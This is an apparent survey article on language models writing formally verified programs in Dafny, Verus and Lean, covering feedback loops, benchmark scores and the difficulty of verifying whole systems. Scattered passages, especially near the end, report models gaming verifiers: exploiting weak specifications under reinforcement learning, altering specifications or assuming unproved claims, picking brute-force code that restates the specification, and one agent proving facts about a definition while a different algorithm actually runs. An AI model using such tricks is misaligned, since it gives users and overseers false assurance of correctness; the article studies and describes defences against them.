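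Treating errors as independent is only an illustration, because the share of programs that are entirely right depends heavily on how the errors are distributed. If each step fails in 1% of programs, that share is 99% when every step fails in the same programs, but zero when each step fails in a different 1%. In practice, one misread definition can spoil every step that uses it, which concentrates errors in fewer programs. A model may also notice an early mistake and fix it later.

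*Refinement*, a method decades older than language models, divides the work into steps small enough to check. The programmer starts with a specification and replaces it with code piece by piece, following fixed rules. To get from a precondition *P* to a postcondition *Q*, for instance, the programmer may choose an intermediate condition *M*, then write one piece of code that leads from *P* to *M* and another from *M* to *Q*. Other rules introduce assignments, branches and loops, and each comes with conditions to prove.

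Cai and colleagues built a tool in which GPT-4 chose the rules and wrote the code while automatic provers checked each step. After repeated failures, the tool went back a step and tried another rule. For the square root, the specification asked for numbers *x* and *y* such that *x*² ≤ *N* < *y*² and *y* exceeds *x* by at most *e*. The first step only had to make *x*² ≤ *N* < *y*² true. Setting *y* to *N*, as the faulty programs did, would fail the check, because *N*² is not greater than *N* when *N* is 1 or less. GPT-4 set *x* to 0 and *y* to *N* + 1, which works for every *N* the precondition allows. The rest of the program halved the interval between *x* and *y* while keeping *x*² ≤ *N* < *y*² true.

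The researchers tried the tool on 157 small programming problems with formal specifications. It produced programs that passed the tests for 150 of them, and the number was the same with about 80 times as many tests. GPT-4 alone, given the same specifications and the English descriptions, solved 148 with the original tests but only 142 with the larger set. The gain was modest, and the tool did not always prove that loops end. But the checks did help, because a proof would have caught the faults that the extra tests exposed.

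In *LLM-based Program Synthesis in Correctness-by-Construction Engineering*, Kodetzki, Grimm and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on the smallest pieces of such programs. A person had already used refinement rules to lay out the loops and branches, so the models only had to write assignments and calls to other functions. One program finds the position *i* of the largest element in an array *A*. Before one of its pieces runs, *i* is the position of the largest of the first *j* elements, and *A*[*j*] is larger still. Afterwards, *i* must be the position of the largest of the first *j* + 1 elements, so the right code is *i* = *j*.

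The study used 57 such specifications and ran each model ten times on every one. KeY, a verifier for Java, checked the results.

| Model | Verified | No code | Right, but KeY could not verify it | Wrong code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 450 (79%) | 30 | 10 | 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 410 (72%) | 12 | 17 | 131 |
| Grok 4.3 | 393 (69%) | 95 | 30 | 52 |
| GPT-5.5 | 384 (67%) | 124 | 30 | 32 |

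The researchers also ran an older kind of tool, which uses a solver to search a restricted set of programs. Every program it returns is correct, but it solved only 6 of the 57 tasks because it cannot handle code that modifies arrays or calls other functions.

GPT-5.5 had the fewest verified results but also the fewest wrong outputs. When it failed, it usually returned nothing, which is much safer than a plausible wrong answer. Across the four models, nearly half of the wrong outputs referred to parts of an object incorrectly, although the prompt told the models to get this right. The success rates seem low for code that is often one line long, but the prompt prohibited explanations, new variables and branches, and the models received no feedback from KeY.

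### Why randomness is not the root fault

Most failures in the refinement study were repeatable, though people often blame these errors on randomness. Claude's code passed in all ten runs on 37 of the 57 tasks and failed in all ten on 8, so running Claude again on those 8 would probably not have helped. If every run had the same 79% chance of success, independent of the others, only about 5 tasks would have passed ten times, and almost certainly none would have failed ten times.

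Always choosing the most probable token removes most of the randomness. But if the most probable program is wrong, the model will write the same wrong program every time. Fan and colleagues used this setting, and VeriFast still rejected more than two-thirds of the outputs.

Different models can also make the same mistake. *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), an article by the security company Trail of Bits, reports that three leading models produced the same Python code when asked to translate a C function that adds 1 to an integer. Python integers can grow without limit, but C integers have a fixed size. C does not define what happens when a signed integer overflows, so its standard permits the larger number that Python returns. The translation is wrong only if the programmer relied on what a particular compiler did, such as wrapping around to a negative number, and the models' agreement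 would not reveal whether that was so.

A random method can be safe if something checks its results. A factoring program could guess *p* at random between 2 and *n* − 1, divide *n* by it, and return an answer only if the remainder is 0. It might take a long time, but it would never return a wrong answer. Compiler developers also rely on checking results. Nobody has proved the assembler and linker used with CompCert correct, but a separate tool, Valex, can check the executable they produce.

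### Whether models are compilers

The essay *LLMs are compilers* (2023) argues that a model compiles English into a programming language. Programmers stopped writing assembly code once compilers became good enough, and the essay predicts that they will stop debugging generated code for the same reason. It acknowledges that models still made mistakes but predicts that they will eventually become as reliable as compilers.

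Di Santi (2026), in *The Obsolescence of High-Level Code*, argues that if nobody reads the generated code, there is little reason to generate it in a language designed for people. Developers would maintain the specification and have a model regenerate low-level code from it after each change. GeneXus, a tool for building business software, is a precedent. Its users maintain a description of their data and business rules and don't read the code it generates. But GeneXus uses fixed rules to generate code, and users must describe their software in its own formal terms.

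To test the idea, Di Santi had a model write an access-control program ten times from one specification. It wrote each version directly in the low-level language of LLVM, a widely used compiler system, without seeing the others. All ten passed the tests, which included 1,000 random requests and compared each answer with a separately written program's answer. Di Santi doesn't present this as a proof of correctness. The sample is also small, since a model that failed 26% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding ten times in a row.

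Trail of Bits rejects the comparison of language models with compilers because a compiler predictably preserves the meaning of a program. A model asked to "add error handling" might catch exceptions, return error codes or write to a log, and it might choose differently next time. Better models would not remove this problem, because even a model that always produced a reasonable program would have to make choices that the request left open.

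Whether the comparison holds depends largely on the input and on what happens to the output. CompCert's theorem applies only when the compiler produces code, so a compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy it. A system that runs a verifier on a model's programs and releases only the ones that satisfy the original formal specification has a theorem of the same form: any program it releases satisfies the specification. But that theorem is about the combined system, not the model alone, and it requires a formal specification, so Trail of Bits has the better argument when the request is in English.

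Even with a verifier, a model differs from a compiler in two ways. First, the model may fail to find a program that the verifier accepts, while the CompCert compiler accepts almost all standard C programs. Second, the model's output is less predictable. When a specification is loose, a regenerated program may give a different correct answer and break other software that depended on the old one. An ordinary compiler usually avoids this because the source program specifies more of the details.

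*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026), which also treats the specification as the real program, recommends using one fixed model version and logging every run. It warns that a compromised model could put the same flaw into everything it generates. A verifier would catch that flaw only if it violated the specification.

### Practical choices

Dividing the work into small pieces makes errors easier to find. *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey of research on models and compilers, describes how tools translate large projects by splitting them into functions or smaller parts, translating each part, and testing or verifying it. Checking each part matters as much as splitting the work. In the calculation with 100 steps, suppose a check catches every error and the model gets one more independent attempt at any step that fails. Each step is then right 99.99% of the time, and the chance that all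 100 are right rises from 37% to 99%. But someone has to write the conditions that connect the parts, and if those conditions are wrong, the program will be wrong even if every part is correct.

Tests are often easy to generate from a formal specification. If a computer can evaluate the postcondition, it can check the program's output on any number of inputs. For factoring, it multiplies *p* by *q* and compares the result with *n*. When the postcondition is harder to evaluate, a separate program, preferably not written by the same model, can supply the expected answers, as in Di Santi's experiment. Tests should also include cases where clauses interact. Di Santi deliberately included two conflicting rules in the specification, which would expose a program that omitted the clause about denials.

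Asking for several candidates helps if the user can recognise a good one. Xu and colleagues found that the chance of at least one successful output doubled on average with 5 attempts and tripled with 32. Without a checker, the user must choose another way, such as taking the most common answer, which fails when the candidates share a mistake.

Asking several models for code may be more useful than asking one model repeatedly. In the study by Kodetzki and colleagues, Claude failed all 30 runs for two versions of a function that adds an element to a list, while Gemini succeeded in all 30. On a function that undoes a change to a bank balance, Claude succeeded in all 30 runs and Gemini in 16.

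A verifier gives the strongest check, and a model can use its error messages to repair a program. But the verifier must use the specification that people approved, not the copy the model returns. Ma and colleagues extract the specification from each finished program, compare it with the original and reject any difference. They also search for assumptions that would let the program skip part of the proof. Fan and colleagues point out that forbidding all changes would block some programs, which cannot pass verification until someone strengthens the specification or alters the code. A model could propose such a change, as long as a person approves it before the verifier uses it.

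## Adding a proof checker: results on small programs

Most systems for verified code generation use the same loop. A model receives a formal specification and writes a program, along with whatever the verifier needs to prove the program correct, such as loop invariants and *lemmas* (smaller facts that the verifier checks separately and can then use in the main proof). If the verifier rejects the result, it returns error messages, which the model uses to write another version. The loop ends when the verifier accepts a version or the attempts run out.

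### One function through two rounds

Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, illustrate Dafny with a function that adds the whole numbers from 0 to *n*. Suppose a model's first attempt looks like this:

```
method Sum(n: int) returns (total: int)
  requires 0 <= n
  ensures 2 * total == n * (n + 1)
{
  total := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant 0 <= i <= n
  {
    i := i + 1;
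    total := total + i;
  }
}
```

The code is correct. For *n* = 3, it adds 1, 2 and 3 and returns 6. But Dafny rejects it because the verifier cannot prove the postcondition. To verify what follows a loop, Dafny uses only the invariants and the fact that the loop condition has become false. Here they imply that *i* = *n* but do not constrain `total`.

In the second round, the model adds the missing invariant below the first one:

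```
    invariant 2 * total == i * (i + 1)
```

Both sides of the invariant are 0 when the loop starts. Each pass raises *i* by 1 and adds the new value to `total`, which adds 2(*i* + 1) to the left side. The left side is then *i*(*i* + 1) + 2(*i* + 1) = (*i* + 1)(*i* + 2), which is the right side with *i* + 1 in place of *i*. When the loop ends, *i* = *n*, so the invariant becomes the postcondition and Dafny accepts the program.

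Dafny would have given the same first error message if the code had been wrong. Suppose the model had put the two lines inside the loop in the opposite order, so that the function returned 0 for *n* = 1. With only the first invariant, Dafny would again report that it could not prove the postcondition. With both invariants, it would report that the loop does not preserve the second one, which makes the bug much easier to locate.

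A practical loop also has to catch programs that pass the proof checker without a real proof that they meet the original specification. AxDafny and the system of Ma and colleagues both reject programs that alter the specification or assume a claim without proof. AxDafny then uses a second model to look for less obvious workarounds, such as redefining a condition so that it is always true.

### Why an unreliable model becomes usable

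A model that writes a correct program 10% of the time is of little use if nobody can tell which programs are correct. A verifier can identify them, and the chance that 20 independent attempts include at least one correct program is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If every attempt fails, the user gets no program.

Real attempts are not independent, but error messages can help a model stop repeating the same mistake. Breen and colleagues translated 250 contest problems into Dafny. GPT-5.5 solved 11.6% of them in one attempt, while AxDafny, with up to 20 attempts, solved 56.4%. Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language to Verified Code*, saw a similar effect with open-weight models, though on only 11 problems. The models almost always failed when they had only an English description. The best of them produced verified programs for 10 of the 11 problems when given the function's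 signature and Dafny's error messages.

Some models cannot make much use of the checker's messages. In *AlgoVeri*, a benchmark described below, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B stopped improving after about three rounds of repair, and its repairs worked no better than the same number of fresh attempts. Gemini-3 Flash, by contrast, nearly tripled its success rate in Dafny over 15 rounds.

### Correct programs that a verifier rejects

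A verifier rejects correct code if the proof is incomplete, as the first version of `Sum` shows. How hard the proof is depends partly on how the model wrote the program. *P³* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares two Lean programs that find the largest number in a list.

The first program is recursive. If the list has one element, it returns that element, and otherwise it returns the larger of the first element and the maximum of the rest. The proof follows the same pattern. If the result for the rest of the list is right, so is the result for the whole list.

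The second program goes through the list and keeps the largest number so far. It is shorter and arguably more natural, but the specification is no longer strong enough to serve as the induction hypothesis, because it doesn't mention the running value. The model has to come up with a more general lemma: for any starting value *a* and any list, the result is either *a* or an element of the list, and is at least as large as *a* and every element. A model that writes this program first may produce many failed proofs before arriving at the lemma.

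Li and colleagues therefore had models sketch the program and proof together before writing either in full. Across three benchmarks and four models, the share of tasks solved was 4.6 to 11.2 percentage points higher than with the better of two simpler methods.

Proofs can also fail because of how the solver searches. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering, 2026) reports that a whole program may fail to verify even though Dafny can prove each required condition separately. Small changes to a proof's structure can determine whether it passes, so an agent may spend a long time rearranging an argument that was already sound.

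### Why small tasks go well

Small programming tasks suit this loop. Their specifications are short, so the model is less likely to omit a clause. The algorithms are usually well known, and the proof may need only one or two invariants, as the proof of `Sum` does. The verifier identifies the exact line and condition it could not prove, and another attempt usually takes minutes and costs little.

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, found that success fell as the model's solution got longer, while specification length was a much weaker predictor of success. That makes sense if proof is the main difficulty, since a short specification can require a long proof.

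Another reason is that small tasks usually need only local reasoning. A red-black tree, a common structure for storing sorted data, stays balanced partly because every path from the root to a leaf passes the same number of black nodes. Rotating part of the tree moves only a few nodes, so proving that a rotation keeps them in order is fairly easy. Proving that insertion works is much harder because the argument has to cover every path in the tree.

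### Scores from 2024 to early 2026

The longest record of results is for DafnyBench, a 2024 collection of 782 Dafny programs with the invariants and other proof hints removed. The model gets the code and specification and has to restore enough hints for Dafny to accept the program. The best model in 2024, Claude 3 Opus, succeeded on 68%. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 89% in 2025, and AxDafny reached 92.7% in 2026 using Gemini 3.1 Pro. Bursuc and colleagues also report 96%, but for that figure they count a program as solved if any of several models solved it.

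In verified code generation, which Bursuc and colleagues call *vericoding*, the model has to write the program as well as the proof. Their benchmark, from September 2025, has 12,504 formal specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean. The main results cover the 6,861 that remained after quality checks and the exclusion of a large group of Lean tasks with weaker specifications. For most tasks, each of nine models had five attempts. At least one model succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The best single model in each language scored 67.5%, 30.9% and 17.9%, respectively.

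The researchers inspected a sample by hand and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language, so some of these successes meant less than they seemed to.

Adding a plain-language description did not significantly improve the results, and scores were slightly lower on average. The test covered only one source of small tasks, with about 157 in each of Dafny and Verus. For such tasks, the specification probably already contains everything the model needs. A description might help more if it suggested an algorithm the model would not otherwise find.

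The three languages had different mixes of tasks, so their scores were not directly comparable. In *AlgoVeri*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) made them comparable by writing equivalent specifications for the same 77 textbook algorithms in all three. They also used a language model to check each verified program and reject any that bypassed the proof or used a simpler algorithm than the one requested. Gemini-3 Flash had 15 rounds of repair and GPT-5.3 Codex had 8.

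| Model and test | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3 Flash, verifier only | 55.8% | 26.0% | 9.1% |
| Gemini-3 Flash, both checks | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, verifier only | 49.4% | 14.3% | 23.4% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, both checks | 42.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |

Scores were well below those on the vericoding benchmark. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to the many elementary tasks in that earlier benchmark. Models did fairly well on sorting and basic data structures but poorly on graph algorithms and balanced trees. Lean accepted 18 of GPT-5.3 Codex's programs, but only 9 of those passed the second check.

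### Why the languages differ

Dafny does much of the proof automatically and leaves out many details of real machines. Its integers have no size limit, and it manages memory for the programmer. In *AlgoVeri*, Gemini's syntax and type errors in Dafny mostly disappeared within a few rounds, so the model could use the remaining rounds to work on the proof.

Verus also uses an automatic solver, but the program has to be valid Rust. The model must follow Rust's rules about which part of a program may change which data, and prove that numbers fit in a fixed number of bits. Gemini kept making syntax and type errors in Verus through all 15 rounds, and many of its attempts never reached the proof.

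In Lean, the model has to supply much more of the argument. Many of Gemini's errors were references to lemmas that do not exist. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that models learned Lean mostly from mathematics, which would leave them less prepared for proofs about code. Keeping the specifications equivalent across languages may also have put Lean at a disadvantage, because some were not written as Lean users would write them.

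Scarce training data affects Dafny as well. Breen and colleagues found about 120,000 Dafny files on GitHub, compared with 400 million in Python. Dafny's lead therefore probably comes more from automation than from models' familiarity with the language. Because of that automation, anyone who trusts a Dafny proof also has to trust Z3, a large program in which researchers have found bugs, whereas Lean's kernel is much smaller.

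The gap between languages also depends on how researchers run the models. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 423 Lean tasks from the vericoding benchmark. With five attempts and no reasoning before answering, the model solved 24.6%, barely more than the 22.5% GPT-5 solved in the original study. Yao then let it reason, remember its earlier attempts and search Lean's mathematics library. The library search addresses the problem of invented lemmas. With these additions, the model solved 60.3% of the tasks when called 10 times per task and 95.0% when called 50 times.

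The extra calls mattered most for 62 tasks on arithmetic with very large numbers. GPT-5.4 had solved 20 of them after 20 calls, 42 after 30 and 54 after 50. Yao suggests that the model may have kept using its first strategy for many rounds before trying a better one.

### Results with the newest models

*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, May 2026) presents 1,006 programming-contest problems in Rust, with Verus specifications and proofs. With one attempt per task, GPT-5.5, the best of ten models, wrote correct code from the description for 97.5% of problems and a correct specification for 57.2%. When given the code and specification, it produced a valid proof for only 13.8%. It completed all three steps from the description alone for 6.8%.

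By October, a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, had proved every program in the collection correct. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) translated the code and specifications into Lean using Rust-Prover, a tool their company makes. The model proved all 1,325 resulting theorems, which covered 1,007 problems. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. Lean accepted 944 proofs at the first official check and the rest within seven checks, though the agents could also run Lean on drafts between official checks.

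One of the programs reverses the digits of a number. It repeatedly moves the last digit of the remaining number to the end of the result, so for 123 the pair (remaining number, result) goes from (123, 0) to (12, 3), (1, 32) and (0, 321). Claude's main invariant was that continuing from the current pair always leads to the expected answer, here 321. Finding such invariants used to be a large part of a human expert's work. Claude wrote this proof, about 150 lines of Lean, in roughly two minutes.

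A better model and repeated feedback both contributed to the improvement over GPT-5.5. Serbanuta and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 5.5 in Verus on the 50 problems with the longest published proofs. It proved 18 on the first attempt, a higher rate than GPT-5.5 achieved across all the problems, and 49 within ten attempts.

Smaller models can do much of this work too. Claude Sonnet 5.5, at its lowest reasoning setting, proved all 50 of the theorems that took Opus the longest. In a comparison on ten theorems, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proved all ten at every setting, while the older Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none.

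These models did not have to write the code, so their task was easier than full verified code generation. But on CLEVER, where the model does write the program, success has also risen sharply, from 1 of 161 problems to as much as 96% of those with sound specifications.

With some human help, models can now prove harder algorithms correct, though programs made of many modules are even more difficult. Wesselink and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 on 37 algorithms, mostly for graphs, the area where models did worst in *AlgoVeri*. One algorithm tests whether a graph would stay connected after the removal of any two of its points. A person approved each specification, which the agent could not then change, and suggested a new direction when the agent got stuck. Before attempting a proof, the agent tested its proposed invariants by running a Python version of the program on random inputs,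 which exposes many false ones with little effort. Many of the proofs took between a few hours and a few days.

### Whether the models had seen the answers

Many of these problems were public before developers trained the models, so some of the success could come from memory, most likely for the code. The *VeriContest* problems come from LeetCode and Codeforces, popular websites where users post solutions. GPT-5.5 could write code for almost all of them but rarely the proofs, which were not yet public. This gap does not show how much memory helped, because the proofs are also harder to write.

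The Verus proofs had been public for months by the time of Claude Opus 5.5, so its 49 successes out of 50 may partly reflect recall. Recall is a weaker explanation for the Lean results because nobody had published Lean proofs of these theorems, but the model could still have reproduced an invariant from a Verus proof. Its invariant for reversing digits was essentially the same as the published one, although there may be few other natural choices.

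DafnyBench provides another test of memorisation, because its answers have been public since 2024. Breen and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 succeeded on only about 55% of the programs on the first try and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 68.5%, lower than would be expected if the models had simply memorised the answers. Most of the remaining gains came from the first five rounds of feedback.

The results on the large-number tasks support the same conclusion. Bursuc and colleagues wrote these tasks for their 2025 benchmark, and the nine models they tested together solved only 8 of the 62 in Lean. GPT-5.4 later solved 54, so it could not have copied most of its proofs from that study. It might have seen Dafny solutions to some of these tasks, but it would still have had to write the Lean proofs.

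Models failed to verify most of the algorithms in *AlgoVeri*, even though these appear in standard textbooks, so familiarity with an algorithm is not enough to verify it. Models probably recall many of the algorithms and some of the invariants, and work out much of the proof using feedback. These results are weaker evidence of how models would perform on unfamiliar software. Serbanuta and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet know how well their method will work on customers' code, for which someone has to write the specifications from scratch.

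### Verified programs that are too slow

Dafny's proof that `Sum` is correct covers every non-negative *n*, including 10¹⁸. At a billion passes per second, the loop would take more than 30 years to add that many numbers. Like the specification for `Max`, the one for `Sum` doesn't limit running time.

In *AxDafny*, Breen and colleagues converted the verified programs for the contest problems to Python and ran them on the original contest tests, which have time and memory limits.

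| Difficulty | Verified | Passed the tests | Ran out of time | Ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75 of 100 | 32 | 39 | 4 |
| Medium | 52 of 100 | 6 | 44 | 2 |

None of the failures was a wrong answer, which is consistent with the programs having been proved correct. One cause was the conversion to Python, which handles structures such as sets and maps slowly. The researchers replaced some of that code with faster versions but could not fully eliminate the problem, so some of the 44 medium programs might pass in a faster language. The other cause was that the specifications did not require efficient algorithms.

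When the verifier is the only check, the loop can favour slow programs, because they are often easier to verify. For example, a program can find a number in a sorted array by checking every element or by using binary search, and checking every element needs a much simpler proof. The second check in *AlgoVeri* caught programs that met the specification with a simpler algorithm than the one requested. A specification can include speed, for instance by limiting the number of steps the program takes, but then the model also has to prove that the program stays within the limit.

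Models also exploit other omissions, particularly when developers train them to satisfy a verifier. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) rewarded an open model whenever Dafny accepted its program. The success rate rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, partly because the model learned to exploit weak specifications. When Tan removed the tasks with weak specifications and trained a model on the rest over several rounds of feedback, the rate rose from 9.7% to only 31.1%.

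People had reviewed the *AxDafny* specifications, which may be why the tests found no wrong answers. When a model writes the specification too, a verified program can still give wrong answers. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) found that 11.5% and 14.8% of such programs failed hidden tests on two benchmarks.

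## Verifying whole systems

Models can now verify most small programs. Large systems are harder because their parts depend on one another, and so do the proofs about those parts. An agent that can prove nearly every function correct may therefore still be unable to prove that the whole system is correct.

### What seL4 cost people

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls memory and decides which program runs. It has about 8,700 lines of C. Gerwin Klein and colleagues, who published the proof of its correctness in 2009, put the proof at about 200,000 lines and the effort at about 20 person-years, nearly half of it spent on tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. Writing the kernel itself took about two person-years. Trend Reader (2026) repeats a common estimate that verified code costs 10 to 30 times as much per line as ordinary code.

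Much of the extra work comes from invariants that span modules. Suppose a kernel must never give the same page of memory to two programs. No single function can guarantee this, because the code that starts programs, the code that ends them and the code that moves memory between them must all preserve it. Each piece may also rely on other invariants, for instance that the list of free pages never includes a page in use. The seL4 proof needed about 150 invariants. Checking each of 100 kernel operations against 150 invariants would give 15,000 cases, most of them trivial.

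The specification grows as well. The top-level specification of seL4 is about 4,900 lines long, more than half the length of the C code, and a person has to judge whether each line matches the intent.

Changes also take more work to verify. In a small program, a change usually affects one proof. Late in the seL4 project, the team added a feature that changed less than 5% of the code, but repairing the proof took about a person-year because the feature affected so many existing invariants.

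Concurrency makes verification harder because a proof has to cover every order in which the steps of different threads can occur. Two threads that take 10 steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways. Klein and colleagues avoided most of this problem by verifying a version of their kernel that runs on one processor core and keeps interrupts off during most of its operations.

### Forty-three repositories

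*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can write and verify whole repositories. It uses parts of 43 real projects, translated into Lean. Thirteen of the projects had already been verified in Dafny, Verus or Coq, and the other 30 are Python libraries. The projects include smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), a validator for web certificates, and libraries for sorting, dates and regular expressions.

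The benchmark has 743 interfaces, each giving a function's name and type, and 2,705 specifications. For example, one specification for a bank ledger is that a new account has a balance of zero. In the main test, the agent had to write a function for every interface and prove every specification. In the other, the researchers supplied the code and the agent wrote only the proofs. Each run lasted up to 90 minutes, and the agent could use Lean throughout. A repository counted as complete only if every proof passed, because one unproved specification leaves room for a bug.

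| Agent, writing code and proofs | Specifications proved | Repositories completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, very high reasoning effort | 87.3% | 27 of 43 |
| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning effort | 65.0% | 2 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.5% | 8 of 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46.9% | 2 of 43 |

In both tests, every agent failed to complete the same ten repositories. The hardest one constructs the real numbers from sets of fractions, and no agent proved any of its 82 specifications. With medium effort, GPT-5.5 proved more specifications than Claude Opus 4.8 but completed a quarter as many repositories, so an agent's average success rate does not reliably predict how often it completes a whole repository.

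These scores probably understate what agents can do now. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 were still writing proofs when their time ran out, and newer models have since appeared. Within five months, a newer model with repeated feedback did far better on *VeriContest* than its predecessors. The best agent in *Vero* was fairly cheap, at about $106 per completed repository.

### Why the failures must cluster

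The average repository has about 63 specifications. If the best agent had an independent 87.3% chance of proving each one, its chance of completing an average repository would be 0.873⁶³, or about 1 in 5,000. It would have a 29% chance of completing the smallest repository, which has 9 specifications. Across all 43 repositories, the agent would be expected to complete about 0.75, but it completed 27.

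The failures were therefore concentrated. Of the 343 specifications that the agent failed to prove, 224 were in just four repositories.

Part of this concentration comes from the scoring. If one module does not compile, the whole repository fails to build and every specification in it counts as unproved. In two of those four repositories, one for Unicode text and one for error-correcting codes, GPT-5.5 scored zero when it wrote the code but proved 36 of 46 and 27 of 48 specifications when the researchers supplied the code. Compilation cannot be the whole explanation, though, because failures also clustered when the agent wrote only proofs. In that setting, it proved 85.8% of specifications and completed 25 repositories.

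Another cause is that many specifications depend on the same missing fact. The `piggybank` repository contains a smart contract that holds money until its owner "smashes" it. Four agents attempted it in both tests, and all eight attempts proved the same 17 specifications and failed on the same 6. Each of the 17 concerns a single call to the contract, such as the requirement that inserting a negative amount fails. An agent can prove these by going through the possible cases.

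The other six cover every state the blockchain can reach, or every sequence of steps it can take. One requires the contract's own record of its balance to match the blockchain's record when no outgoing payments are pending. To prove this, an agent has to find an invariant that holds at the start and that every possible step preserves, because checking single calls is not enough. No agent found such an invariant, and more attempts at the individual proofs would not have helped.

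For the certificate validator, the best of eight attempts proved 112 of 119 specifications, and none proved the other seven. Four of these concern wildcard names, such as one that covers every address ending in example.com. The other three concern extracting fields from a parsed certificate.

Ye and colleagues also looked for features that predict failure. Agents failed most often, 47.1% of the time, on specifications that require an output to account for every relevant input. Within a repository, they failed 11.7 percentage points more often on specifications that call the same function repeatedly than on others, and 14.9 points more often on those that use a definition supplied by the benchmark. Whether a specification involved several modules made little difference. The main obstacle thus seems to be reasoning about long sequences of steps and layers of definitions, rather than the boundaries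 between modules. Large systems have more of these steps and layers, which may also partly explain why models' TLA+ specifications were worse for the complex systems in *SysMoBench*.

### Planning a library of lemmas

A person who verifies a large system first proves general facts and then uses them in many proofs. Successful agents did the same. Across the 82 complete solutions in *Vero*, helper lemmas typically made up more than 70% of the proof, and in 80 of those solutions at least two specifications relied on the same lemma.

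The longest solution was for a contract that stores deposits in a Merkle tree, a structure that summarises a long list in one short value. GPT-5.5 wrote 6,052 lines of proof, with 99 helpers arranged in layers that established facts about bits first, then trees, then Merkle trees, and finally the contract.

One specification requires that adding a batch of deposits give the same result as adding them one at a time. Direct induction on the size of the batch fails because the proof for the next deposit requires that the earlier ones left the contract in a valid state, which the original statement does not guarantee. The agent instead used induction to prove a stronger lemma with five conclusions: after any number of deposits, the state is valid, the new values follow the old ones in order, and three settings, including the height of the tree, are unchanged.

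Weaker attempts fail more often when a proof needs a long chain of lemmas. Ye and colleagues used GPT-5.5's complete solutions to count the layers of helper lemmas each specification needed. In the other seven sets of attempts, agents proved more than 80% of the specifications that needed no helper lemmas. Of those that needed at least four layers, agents proved 51% when they also wrote the code and 39% when they did not.

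In *VeriSoftBench*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with models from late 2025. They asked models to prove 500 theorems, one at a time, from 23 Lean projects, including compilers and cryptographic circuits. The average theorem directly uses about 12 definitions and lemmas from elsewhere in its project, or about 38 counting the ones those depend on.

Gemini 3 Pro, the best model tested on all 500, solved 34.8% when it received the whole repository, or as much as would fit in its input. It solved 41.0% when the researchers picked out the relevant definitions and lemmas. Finding the right material is therefore part of the difficulty, but even a model that has everything it needs usually fails. On the two largest repositories, Gemini solved only 10.9% with the whole repository and 17.6% with the selected material.

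Success also fell as chains of dependencies got longer. With the selected material, Gemini's success rate was 44% lower for theorems with chains of seven or more links than for those with one to three. On a separate set of 100 tasks, Gemini solved 65% when it could see the earlier lemmas in the same file and 41% under the standard conditions, which hide them.

The 2025 benchmark VeruSAGE-Bench has 849 proof tasks from eight Rust systems that people had verified with Verus. The best agent in the original study completed more than 80% of them. As Ye and colleagues point out, benchmarks of this kind supply the finished code, so the agent never has to change the code and repair the proofs that depend on it. A high score therefore does not show that an agent could have verified any of the eight systems from scratch. Similarly, proving 87.3% of the specifications in *Vero* left 16 repositories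 incomplete.

With a good plan, agents can build very large libraries of lemmas. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University research group, describes the platform on which Claude produced the first computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof took 11 days and has 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of Lean. The platform keeps every statement in one shared tree and records which theorems depend on which, so many agents can work on different branches at once. Software is less convenient to verify than a fixed theorem because a team may change its program at any time, even halfway through the proof.

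### When the agent also writes the code

An agent that writes its own code can choose a program that is easy to verify. One repository in *Vero* contains the Hungarian algorithm, an efficient way to assign workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. Proving it correct requires an invariant that connects every step to the best possible assignment. When the agents were free to write the code themselves, three of the four avoided needing that invariant by writing a program that tries every assignment and keeps the cheapest. That program almost restates the specification, so its proof is short. But 20 workers have about 2.4 quintillion possible assignments, so the program would be too slow to use in practice.

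Other substitutions were sensible. For two repositories, an agent replaced a handwritten merge sort with the one in Lean's standard library, which comes with lemmas about sorting. In the five cases of substitution that Ye and colleagues examined, agents proved all 250 specifications, compared with 201 when they had to use the supplied code.

However, agents rarely used this freedom once they were stuck. In a repository about polynomials, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote its own version of a function that the specifications already defined, then tried in 16 files to prove that the two versions always agree. It could have avoided this proof by copying the supplied definition. The attempt ended with 17 of 48 specifications proved. Most agents settled on their code early and spent the remaining time on proofs, even when a different program would have been easier to verify.

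One agent, asked to find the shortest path through a weighted network, separated its proofs from the code that would run. For the proofs, it defined its function as the length of the shortest path, if one exists, without giving any method for finding it. It then used a Lean feature that runs different code when the program executes, and attached an ordinary shortest-path algorithm. The proofs were true by definition but did not apply to that algorithm. Testing could not have exposed the trick, since the algorithm gave the right answer on all 20,440 networks the researchers generated. The benchmark now rejects any solution that uses this feature.

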